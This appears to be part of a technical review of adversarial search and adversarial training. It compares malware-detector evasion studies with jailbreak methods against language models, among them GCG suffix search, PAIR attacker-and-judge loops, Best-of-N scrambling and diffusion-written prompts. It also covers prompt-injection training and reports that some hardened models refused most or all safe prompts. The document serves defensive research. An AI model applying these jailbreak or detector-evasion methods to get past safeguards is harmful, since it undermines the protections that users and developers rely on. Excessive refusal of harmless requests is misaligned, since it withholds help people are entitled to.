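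### Estimating the effect of a token swap

For text, the basic tool is an estimate of what a swap would do to the loss. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed it for classifiers that read text one character at a time. They represent the character at position $i$ as a vector with a single 1. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ changes entry $a$ from 1 to 0 and entry $b$ from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

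$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

BCA estimates the gain in the same way, but for a feature with only two possible values. For text, one forward pass to compute the model's output and one backward pass to compute the gradient are enough to estimate the effect of every swap at every position. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 640,000 estimates.

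Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search to combine multiple swaps. The search keeps several promising texts (10 in their experiments), extends each by one more swap, and computes new gradients. For $r$ swaps and a beam of $b$ texts, it takes about $br$ forward and backward passes. Testing every possible swap exactly would take about $brL|\mathcal V|$ forward passes, where $L$ here is the length of the text and $\mathcal V$ is the alphabet. They also used the search to insert and delete characters, treating each insertion or deletion as a series of swaps. The search made a news classifier choose the wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles.

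Ebrahimi and colleagues used a faster search for training. They computed the gradient once and made all the highest-scoring swaps together, changing 20% of the characters. This ignores how the swaps affect one another, as BGA does when it switches many features in one step. They also left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to compute. They then tested the trained model with the full beam search, a stronger attack than the one used in training.

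Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, made a similar compromise for models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. They trained with a single step of gradient-guided swaps but tested with a beam search that tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. They warn that a model can look more robust than it is when the test attack has a smaller budget.

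### Greedy coordinate gradient

Tamber and colleagues put HotFlip in the same family as GCG, the suffix search that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG uses the estimate from HotFlip only to make a shortlist. For a suffix of 20 tokens, each step works like this:

1. Estimate the effect of every possible swap from one gradient computation.
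2. For each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw 512 candidates, each of which changes one randomly chosen position to a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 candidates and move to the one that makes the target reply most likely.

Each step tests at most 512 of the 5,120 swaps on the shortlists, which is less than 0.1% of all 640,000 single swaps. Zou and colleagues repeat the step 500 times. Their target is another shortcut, because it covers only the opening of a compliant reply, and they rely on the model to keep complying once it has begun.

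AutoPrompt, an older method, works like GCG except that it chooses a single position before each step and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 candidates per step and had them search for prompts that would make a model produce a particular harmful sentence word for word. On Vicuna-7B, GCG, which spreads its tests over all positions, succeeded for 88% of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

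Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, resemble dFGSM and rFGSM in that they optimize continuous quantities and convert the result to tokens. Neither produced an exact match on either model. The same approach works far better on malware features, where dFGSM and rFGSM evaded an undefended detector almost every time. One likely reason is that a malware feature can only round to 0 or 1, while a token's embedding has to round to one of 32,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, where even the nearest point may be far away. The malware attacks also had an easier task, because they could add any number of features and only had to change a yes-or-no verdict.

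Mazeika and colleagues used GCG inside a training loop and called the method R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). They kept a pool of 180 attacks. Before each model update, they drew eight from the pool and improved each with five GCG steps against the current parameters. Over 500 updates this comes to 20,000 GCG steps, only as many as in 40 full attacks of 500 steps each. To keep the attacks varied, they restarted a fifth of the pool every 50 updates.

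### Search by another language model

A search can also work without gradients. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) describe PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses an attacker model to write a prompt and a judge to decide whether the target model's reply counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker model uses the prompt, the reply and the verdict to write a new prompt. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so it sends the target at most 90 prompts.

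Fu and Wang write this kind of search as

$$\min_{\hat x \sim \mathcal A(x)} -\log p_\theta(y \mid \hat x),$$

where $x$ is the original request, $y$ is the harmful reply and $\mathcal A(x)$ stands for the rewrites that the attacker produces. Unlike with suffixes, the allowed set depends on the attacker model and its instructions. A defender who switches to a different attacker model is, in effect, training against a different set of edits.

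The search also depends on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. They chose Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier, because it mistook only 7% of harmless cases for jailbreaks, although it missed 47% of the real ones. Avoiding false alarms makes sense when measuring an attack, because they inflate the success rate. In training, missed jailbreaks also matter, because the search may discard the edit that the model needs to learn from.

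Results vary so much with the setup that it is hard to say which search is stronger. Zou and colleagues and Chao and colleagues both ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, but they used different requests and judged the replies differently. GCG succeeded on 56% of harmful requests in the tests by Zou and colleagues and on 2% in those by Chao and colleagues, where PAIR succeeded on 4%. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 56%.

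*SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) builds a version of PAIR into training against prompt injection. For every training example, an attacker model proposes eight versions of the planted instruction. The current target model responds to each, and a judge scores each response from 1 to 10 on how far it follows the planted instruction. The highest-scoring version goes into the next round, along with the judge's suggestions. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the target model trains on the best injection. The outer loop resembles SLEIPNIR's because the search runs against the latest parameters before each update. But the search maximizes the judge's score rather than the training loss, so even a perfect search would not necessarily find the inner maximum.

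### Propose, score, keep

BCA, GCG and the search by Chen and colleagues all propose edits, score them and keep the best.

| | BCA | GCG | Search by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The switch with the highest estimated gain | 512 random swaps from gradient-based shortlists | Eight versions from an attacker model |
| Score | Exact loss of the new vector | Exact probability of the target reply, for each candidate | A judge's mark for each response |
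| Keep | The highest-loss version from all steps | The best candidate from the current step | The version with the best mark |

The main difference between BCA and GCG is when they check the gradient's estimates. BCA makes the switch with the highest estimate and measures its true effect only afterward. A bad estimate wastes a step, although BCA still returns the best version it has found. GCG tests hundreds of swaps before making one, which guards against the gradient's errors on large changes. BCA might also benefit from testing a shortlist, and on a small network the extra tests would take little compute.

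Like BCA, GCG moves at every step, even if all the candidates are worse than the current suffix, so it can leave a point where ordinary greedy search would stop. GCG also chooses candidates randomly, so two runs from the same starting suffix can produce different attacks, while BCA's result is fixed except for ties.

The searches also differ in how their edits accumulate. BCA begins with the original file and usually adds one more feature at each step, so a longer search can produce a larger edit. GCG's suffix has a fixed length, so a longer search changes only which tokens are in it. An attacker model can rewrite everything at once, so it can make changes that work only in combination.

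### What the searches cost

| Search | Computation for one example |
|---|---|
| SLEIPNIR, any of its four searches | 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
| Grosse and colleagues | At most 20 forward and 20 backward passes |
| HotFlip, as used in training | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| GCG, full attack | 256,000 forward and 500 backward passes |
| GCG in R2D2, per model update | 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes |
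| PAIR | At most 90 replies from the target, plus the attacker and judge |
| Chen and colleagues | 240 responses from the target, plus the attacker and judge |

A pass through a language model takes far more arithmetic than a pass through a malware detector. The SLEIPNIR detector has three hidden layers and about 7 million parameters, nearly all of them in the connections from its 22,761 inputs. A language model the size of the one Mazeika and colleagues trained has 7 billion, and it uses almost all of them for every token it reads. If a request, suffix and target reply total 100 tokens, one GCG attack takes around 170 million times as much arithmetic as one SLEIPNIR search. Because each SLEIPNIR search needs so little computation, Al-Dujaili and colleagues could run a new one for each of 11,400 malicious files in all 150 passes over the training data, a total of about 86 million gradient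 steps, on a single gaming graphics card.

Each of PAIR's 90 prompts takes more computation than each of GCG's 256,000 evaluations, so the two counts are not directly comparable either. A GCG evaluation is one pass over a prompt and a fixed target text. For each prompt in PAIR, the attacker model writes the prompt and an assessment of it, the target model writes a reply of up to 150 tokens, and the judge reads the result. PAIR still takes far less computation overall, but the difference is smaller than the ratio of about 2,800 between the counts suggests.

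Searching in the embedding space takes much less computation than searching over tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues used 10 forward and 10 backward passes per example, and by their count an attack in R2D2 takes 128.5 times as many passes. For whole training runs they give a ratio of 299, which is less certain because it relies on a total of about 166 million passes for R2D2. The settings that Mazeika and colleagues describe imply about 10 million, or 82 million if each of their eight GPUs ran its own eight attacks.

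Even then, the search can take up most of the training time. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied classifiers built from language models, using a search that alters the numbers inside a hidden layer. They estimate that eight steps of this search account for about two-thirds of the training computation. They instead run the search on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing the quarter of the neurons in certain layers that seem to matter least, and then apply the resulting change to the full model. This saves about 20% of the computation in each training step, but it adds another approximation, because the worst change for the copy may not be the worst for the full model.

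Chen and colleagues give figures for a rough comparison between searching by gradient and searching with a language model. They put the fastest gradient-guided attacks on tokens at about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, the attacks alone would take about 319 GPU-hours for one pass over their 19,157 training examples. At the 20 minutes per attack that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GCG, they would take about 6,400. The full training run by Chen and colleagues, which included the language-model search and the updates to an eight-billion-parameter model, took 288 GPU-hours (18 hours on 16 GPUs).

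The 288 GPU-hours exclude the computation for the attacker and the judge, which were Google models that Chen and colleagues used through a commercial API. At 240 attempts per example, the judge had to mark about 4.6 million responses. With both models included, the language-model search may well have used more computation than the fastest gradient-guided attacks would have. It also might not have saved much time, since 319 GPU-hours of gradient-guided attacks would take about 20 hours, plus training time, if the work divided evenly among the same 16 GPUs.

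## Did robustness to one malware attack carry over to others?

The four SLEIPNIR searches and the one by Grosse and colleagues all search the same allowed set, $S(x)$, which contains every version of a file that keeps its original features. If one of these searches always found the worst version, a detector that withstood it would also withstand the others. Testing a detector on attacks not used in its training therefore roughly indicates how much the training search missed.

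### Six networks, five attacks

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign Windows files, with 60% for training, 20% for choosing the final parameters and 20% for testing. They trained six networks of the same design: one on unaltered files, four with SLEIPNIR's searches and one with the search by Grosse and colleagues. Then they ran all five attacks against every network. These are the evasion rates, in percent, on the 3,800 malicious test files:

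| Trained with | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse search | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

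(dFGSM rounds with a fixed threshold and rFGSM with random ones. BGA can switch many features per step, and BCA switches one.)

Every network resisted the attack it was trained against. The dFGSM and BGA networks missed no more malware under their own attacks than under no attack. But this is weak evidence of robustness, because other attacks, choosing from the same set of allowed versions, evaded the dFGSM network 99.2% of the time and the BGA network 68.4%. The highest evasion rate in each row is only a lower bound on the rate the worst allowed edits would achieve.

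The rFGSM network did best, missing at most 7.0% of malware under the four SLEIPNIR attacks, compared with 5.7% under no attack. But it missed 35.0% under the Grosse search, so even random rounding had failed to find damaging edits for about a third of the malware.

Training with random rounding (rFGSM) also caused more false alarms. The rFGSM network labeled 11.8% of benign test files malicious, 3.6 percentage points more than the ordinarily trained network. But it caught 2.4 points more of the unaltered malware, and half of the test files were malware, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. If 10% of files were malicious, a share that later Android studies treat as realistic, the rFGSM network would produce about 32 more false alarms and two more detections per 1,000 files. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that the features added to malware during training make it look more like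 benign software, so the network labels more of both malicious.

### Was the training attack too weak?

The network trained against BCA missed 7.9% of malware under BCA and 99.5% under dFGSM and rFGSM. BCA was by far the weakest of the five attacks, evading the undefended network only 41.7% of the time. It could add at most 50 features, so the network never trained on files with hundreds or thousands of additions. The poor results against dFGSM and rFGSM may therefore reflect BCA's weakness rather than robustness being specific to the type of attack used in training.

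The networks trained with rFGSM, BGA and the Grosse search mostly stayed robust against BCA. They missed between 6.8% and 14.1% of malware under that attack, at most 3.3 points more than under no attack, so robustness was not simply specific to attack type. But the network trained with BCA missed 98.6% of malware under the Grosse search, even though that search is the attack most similar to BCA.

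BCA may have been weak mainly because it chose its additions badly, rather than because it was limited to 50. Al-Dujaili and colleagues give 50 steps as the setting for the whole table. If that includes the Grosse search, it evaded the undefended network 99.7% of the time with at most 50 additions. BCA may often have got stuck trying to remove an original feature.

Weak training attacks don't explain every failure, though. dFGSM evaded the undefended network as often as rFGSM did, and the two searches differ only in how they round. Yet under the Grosse search, the network trained on dFGSM missed 99.2% of malware, while the one trained on rFGSM missed 35.0%. The table has only one network per method, so chance variation in training could explain part of this 64-point gap, but probably not all of it.

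### Does covering more variants predict robustness?

Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the success of random rounding to coverage, which they measure as the number of different malicious vectors that appear in training divided by the number of original malicious files. They reason that training on more versions of a file approximates the inner maximization more thoroughly.

Coverage was 4.0 for rFGSM, 3.5 for BGA, 2.6 for dFGSM, 1.6 for the Grosse search and 1.0 for BCA. The average evasion rate under attacks other than a network's own rises in exactly the same order: 13.7%, 34.2%, 38.8%, 47.6% and 97.4%. If coverage had nothing to do with robustness, five networks would fall into this order only once in 120 times. (The sixth network, with ordinary training, had a coverage of 1.0 and did about as badly as the BCA network.)

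The correlation is probably real, but six networks are not enough to show that coverage is the cause. The searches also differ in strength, in randomness and in how many features they add. Isolating coverage would require changing the number of variants while keeping the search the same. The match between coverage and robustness also depends on averaging across searches. An attacker who can try every search will use whichever works best. Against that attacker, the dFGSM network had higher coverage but did worse, at 99.2%, than the network trained with the Grosse search, at 69.3%.

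Even a coverage of 4.0 is tiny. Over 150 passes through the data, rFGSM returned about four different versions of each file out of a possible 150, from an allowed set that can have $2^{22{,}661}$ members. Which versions the network trains on must matter more than how many. Al-Dujaili and colleagues note that the measure ignores where the versions lie relative to benign files. In a follow-up, *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss landscapes of hardened networks instead. Flat landscapes, which researchers already associated with good generalization in ordinary networks, coincided with robustness to attacks from other sources.

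### Attackers who know the defense

A later contest used the same 22,761 features and addition-only rule as SLEIPNIR, but its nine teams had to attack unknown defenses and defend against unknown attacks. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) reports that attacks did not seem to transfer from one defense to another. Attacks evaded detection less often when the attacker did not know the exact network, even if they knew the defense method. A detector can therefore look robust only because the test files came from an attack on a different network.

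Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector. Their attack, σ-binary, looks for the fewest changes that make a detector classify malware as benign. It runs for up to 10,000 gradient steps per file, compared with SLEIPNIR's 50. They tested it on detectors that use 10,000 yes-or-no features of Android apps, including one trained with SLEIPNIR's random rounding. The table shows, in percent, the share of malware that evaded each detector within a limit on the number of changed features, and each detector's false-positive rate.

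| Training | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered apps | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 3.13 |
| rFGSM | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 6.45 |
| Mixture of attacks (MaxMA) | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 9.61 |
| Mixture of attacks plus a second detector (PAD-SMA) | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 10.43 |

Training with rFGSM made evasion harder, raising the median number of changes in a successful attack from 4 to 10, but evasion became rare only for attackers who could change just a few features. Robustness from training on the mixture of attacks carried over better when attackers were limited to 10 or 50 changes, but with no limit it also failed almost completely. Training on the mixture also produced a false-positive rate three times that of the undefended detector.

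Adversarial training could fail even against an attack similar to the one used in training. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also attacked the rFGSM-trained detector with a gradient search of the same family as rFGSM, run for 10,000 steps with a better rounding method. It evaded the detector 85.47% of the time. This suggests that low evasion rates under a short training search can reflect the search's limits more than the detector's robustness.

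Jafari and Shameli-Sendi trained their own Android detector, so their figures apply to SLEIPNIR's method, not the 2018 network. Their rounding procedure, as written, can also set features to 0, so some of the successful attacks they counted may have removed features, which the addition-only rule forbids.

The last row of the table shows how much the choice of test attack matters. *PAD* (2023) reported detection accuracies above 83.45% against 27 attacks. Its second detector flags files that look altered, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi treated every flagged file as malicious. The σ-binary attack succeeded on 3.32% of malware when it did not try to evade the second detector, and on 94.56% when it searched for files that would pass both.

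### What a thousand Android detectors add

For *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024), Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors over six months to find out when adversarial training works. Their framework, Rubik, varies the dataset, features, type of detector and training attack. They measure the gain from adversarial training as the trained detector's accuracy under attack minus an ordinary detector's accuracy under the same attack, so attacks that would have failed anyway don't count toward the gain.

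One neural network used 10,000 features, most of them absent from any given app. Training it on PK-Greedy, an attack that uses full knowledge of the detector, raised its robustness to that attack by 63.6%. Its robustness to EvadeDroid, which uses only the detector's outputs, rose by 0.3%. Training another network on JSMA, a fast gradient-based search of the kind Grosse and colleagues used, raised robustness by 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid, although the training included neither attack.

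Robustness carried over more widely when the detectors used a compact set of 379 features. A linear detector trained with EvadeDroid gained 31.7% against PK-Greedy with these features, but only 0.5% with the 10,000-feature set. Bostani and colleagues attribute carry-over to overlap between the features changed in training and those changed by the new attack. They counted how often each feature changed in training and in the attacks, and found many that were important in both. This explanation is more specific than coverage, since a few relevant variants could help more than many irrelevant ones. But the plots they discuss all come from cases where robustness did carry over, so they don't show that the overlap was smaller where it failed to.

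The Rubik results also show that a stronger training attack is not always better. PGD (projected gradient descent) found edits with a higher loss than JSMA did, which should make it the better approximation to the inner maximum. Yet of 240 detectors trained with JSMA, 120 resisted the two test attacks better than the corresponding detectors trained with PGD. Raising PGD's limit from 100 changes to as many as 800 brought little or no benefit, and sometimes did harm. With the limit fixed at 50 changes, neural networks often became more robust when a larger share of the training malware was altered, so adding more variants seems to have helped more than allowing bigger edits.

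Flatness looks less promising as a guide to robustness than it did in 2018. Bostani and colleagues measured roughness as how often a detector's verdict changes at random points around a training example, which differs from the flatness that Huang and colleagues plotted. For one decision tree, accuracy under PK-Greedy fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the limit on changes rose from 50 to 55, then recovered to 49.2% at 60, while roughness barely changed. These swings may be partly chance, because the study used fixed random seeds rather than repeated runs.

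PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid differ both in how they search for edits and in which edits they can make to an app. When training on one fails to protect against the other, either difference could be the reason. Separating the two requires an experiment that holds the set of possible edits constant.

### Training against a learned attack policy

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) let every attack choose from the same edits, which were fragments of code taken from benign apps. The REPLICANT attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The version used for training adds one fragment at a time and earns a reward when the detector's malicious score falls. The comparison attack, APG, greedily picks the fragments that contribute most to a benign verdict.

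McFadden and colleagues hardened seven types of detector with each attack for 15 rounds, retraining the detector on evasive apps from each round. They tested only malware that every detector had caught before alteration, so these attack success rates, in percent, exclude files that a detector would have missed anyway.

| Detector | Trained with REPLICANT, tested on REPLICANT | Trained with REPLICANT, tested on APG | Trained with APG, tested on APG | Trained with APG, tested on REPLICANT |
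|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (linear) | 9.8 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| SecSVM (linear) | 8.9 | 9.3 | 49.3 | 48.4 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 77.4 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 16.0 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 86.9 |
| HCC (neural network) | 18.2 | 51.2 | 46.6 | 25.7 |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 7.6 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 86.4 |
| Mean | 9.9 | 16.3 | 35.6 | 62.4 |

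Training with REPLICANT protected most detectors against APG, an attack they had not trained on. In six of the seven cases APG succeeded at most 17.2% of the time. HCC was the exception, at 51.2%, about the same as after training with APG itself.

Training against APG protected detectors much less reliably against REPLICANT, and results varied widely around the mean of 62.4%. The random forest, RAMDA and DRMD remained highly vulnerable to REPLICANT, although they were fairly well protected against APG. The training gave the SVM no protection against either attack. DeepDrebin was about equally robust to both. It follows the design of Grosse and colleagues, which makes it the closest of the seven detectors to the SLEIPNIR network.

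Weak training attacks again seem to be part of the explanation. McFadden and colleagues also ran APG and REPLICANT on seven detectors without adversarial training, letting the attacker practice on a similar detector before making 20 attempts at the real one. APG evaded DRMD only 25.2% of the time, RAMDA 64.5% and the random forest 65.8%, but it evaded each of the other four at least 94.5% of the time. REPLICANT evaded each of the seven at least 90.2% of the time. The three detectors that APG evaded least often are the same three for which APG training helped against APG but failed badly against REPLICANT.

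McFadden and colleagues credit diversity. APG is deterministic and repeatedly uses a small group of fragments. REPLICANT's policy makes random choices while it is learning, and the defender keeps every evasive app it finds, so the detector trains on many variants of the same malware. Random rounding had a similar advantage in SLEIPNIR. Rullo (2026) similarly argues in *Phantomware* that greedily selecting effective changes tends to reduce the variety of altered files. But Rullo also argues that evasion attacks in general can't guarantee enough variety for robust training.

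The experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of strength, because REPLICANT is both the more varied and the stronger attack. A fairer test of diversity would compare training on two equally strong attacks that differ in diversity, or on a varied and a narrow selection of REPLICANT's results.

The broader protection also reduced accuracy somewhat on unaltered apps at first. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed malware, was 80.4 for the original detectors, 77.3 after APG training and 74.8 after REPLICANT training. Over three years, as new apps came to differ more from the training data, the ranking reversed, with averages of 26.7, 27.8 and 29.5 respectively.

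### When the attacker gains new edits

Adversarial training protects only against edits in the allowed set, even if its search over that set is perfect. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared two attacks that make very different edits. PGD makes small numerical changes to a detector's input, while MalGuise uses a tree search to choose its changes. Training against MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise. The min-max objective gives no reason to expect better transfer, because each attack can produce inputs that the other can't.

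McFadden and colleagues tested the effect of new edits directly. They repeated the training with only half of the code fragments, then gave the attacker the missing ones in steps of 10% of the full set. REPLICANT evaded the detectors it had helped to train 8.7% of the time when it had only the fragments used in training, and 91.3% of the time when it had the full set. Against detectors trained with APG, the evasion rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%, so the advantage of REPLICANT training shrank from about 41 points to about five.

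## Did robustness to one attack carry over in language models?

Adversarial training has protected language models, like malware detectors, well against the attack used in training and its close relatives, but much less well against attacks that change the prompt in other ways. The early evidence comes from R2D2, a 2024 method by Mazeika and colleagues that runs GCG, a gradient-guided suffix search, during training.

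### R2D2 and rewritten requests

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an openly available base model, for 500 updates. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base, whose developers had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. These are the attack success rates, in percent, on 400 harmful requests:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 65.8 | 14.2 |
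| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |

Robustness carried over to AutoPrompt, which searches over tokens much as GCG does. It also carried over to jailbreaks that people had written and to AutoDAN, which evolves such jailbreaks by mutation and selection. The last three attacks in the table use a language model to write new prompts in ordinary language, and against these R2D2 helped much less. (TAP extends PAIR by trying several rewrites at each stage and dropping the weak ones.)

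Zephyr complied with most requests without any attack, so part of the improvement came from learning to refuse. The 200 requests that need no accompanying text best separate this effect from resistance to attacks. The R2D2 model complied with 1.0% of these when asked directly and with none under GCG, but with 57.5% under PAIR and 76.5% under TAP. Zephyr complied with 83.0% under TAP, so R2D2 made little difference against that attack.

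The R2D2 model may have learned to treat a gibberish suffix as a reason to refuse. On another 100 requests, each with a supporting text, it complied with 48% when asked directly but only 21% when GCG added a suffix optimized to make it comply. Relying on this cue would not help a model resist a fluent rewrite. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several diverse attacks.

They also checked that the model could still hold a conversation. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversational ability, against 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. But MT-Bench doesn't show how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the R2D2 procedure on Mistral 7B and measured this with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. They also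 tested the model on GCG attacks made once and replayed, and on new ones made for each saved version of the model. All figures from these tests are percentages.

| Updates | Safe prompts refused | Success of replayed GCG | Success of new GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 66.4 | 3.5 | 41.5 |
| 500 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 61.3 |

After 50 updates no attack worked, but the model also refused every safe prompt, and human annotators found none of its replies to 60 ordinary requests helpful. As the model became more willing to answer, attacks began to work again, and tests with replayed attacks greatly underestimated the problem.

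These figures don't overturn the earlier result. Mazeika and colleagues also made their GCG attacks against the finished model, and only 5.5% succeeded after the same number of updates. Lan and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which may be why their model was less robust.

An experiment by Lan and colleagues supports a link between robustness and excessive refusal. After 500 updates, they removed three directions from the model's activations at one layer. The success rate of replayed GCG attacks fell from 25% to zero, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 22.8% to 96.8%. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how the model treats harmless requests.

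### One model, five attacks

Later methods mostly replaced the search over tokens with cheaper ones. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested several of them on Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests and five attacks:

- GCG.
- PAIR, limited to one conversation of 20 rounds.
- Best-of-N, which tries 1,000 copies of the request with randomly scrambled words, capitals and characters.
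- Repeated sampling, which draws 1,000 replies to the unaltered request.
- Inpainting, which tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion language model.

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can continue a prompt but can't easily work out which prompt would have led to a given reply. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so given a harmful reply, it can fill in a prompt that might have come before. This requires no gradients from the target model, and the resulting prompts often work on several models.

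The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Any" is the share of requests for which at least one of the five attacks succeeded. The last column is the XSTest compliance score, which is higher when a model answers more of the safe prompts.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | Inpainting | Any | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 0.660 |
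| Embedding perturbations | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 0.464 |
| Perturbations of hidden layers | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 0.444 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 0.672 |
| Mixed discrete and continuous (MixAT) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 0.456 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 0.536 |
| Diffusion prompts and embedding perturbations | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 0.464 |

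(Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful content. That training included XSTest prompts, so its XSTest score isn't comparable with the others.)

Robustness from training on small changes to the embeddings carried over well to GCG, although the training involved no search over tokens. The training also stopped Best-of-N, which had previously succeeded on 99% of requests. But inpainting still succeeded on 88%, and adding discrete attacks to the training, as MixAT does, only reduced this to 77%.

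Inpainting had about as many attempts per request as Best-of-N and repeated sampling, so the number of attempts alone can't explain its success. The number of attempts may explain part of the difference between inpainting and PAIR, which also writes fluent prompts but had only 20 rounds. A low success rate after 20 rounds of PAIR is weak evidence of how a model would handle fluent prompts in general.

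### Missing the worst edit and missing the prompt

Hu and colleagues explain these failures by dividing the error of adversarial training into two parts. Let $q$ be the distribution of prompts and harmful replies in natural language, and let $\Delta$ be the allowed changes to a prompt's embeddings. The quantity a defender would like to reduce is

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

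Training works with $n$ stored examples and with the changes $\hat\delta_i$ that its search happens to find. Writing $\ell_i$ for the true maximum on example $i$, and $\hat\ell_i$ for the loss at $\hat\delta_i$, the shortfall is

$$R(\theta) - \frac1n\sum_i \hat\ell_i \;=\; \Big(R(\theta) - \frac1n\sum_i \ell_i\Big) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i\big(\ell_i - \hat\ell_i\big).$$

The last term is the search error, which comes from failing to find the worst change near each prompt. The term in large brackets is the coverage error, which arises because the stored prompts don't represent all the ways people might ask. A perfect search would remove the search error but would not reduce the coverage error. Hu and colleagues illustrate the coverage error with requests put into the past tense or translated into another language. Neither is an optimized attack, but a model may comply because nothing similar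 appeared in its training.

Poor coverage and poor search are harder to separate in their experiments than in the formula. They set the limit on embedding changes so high that only the number of gradient steps restricted the search. An unlimited change could in principle turn a prompt's embeddings into those of any other prompt of the same length, so some of what looks like poor coverage is also poor search. The distinction is still useful in practice, because 20 gradient steps from one prompt are unlikely to reach a natural rewording of it.

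### Training on sampled prompts

The method that Hu and colleagues propose, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both errors:

1. Take a harmful reply $y$ and sample 1,000 prompts for it from a diffusion language model.
2. Run the prompts on the target model and keep the 16 that draw out the most harmful answers. For 100 harmful behaviors this gives 1,600 prompts.
3. During training, search for a harmful change $\delta$ to each prompt's embeddings, and update the model to make $y$ less likely and a refusal $r$ more likely.

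The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{y,\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda K(\theta),$$

where $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts and $K$ penalizes changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

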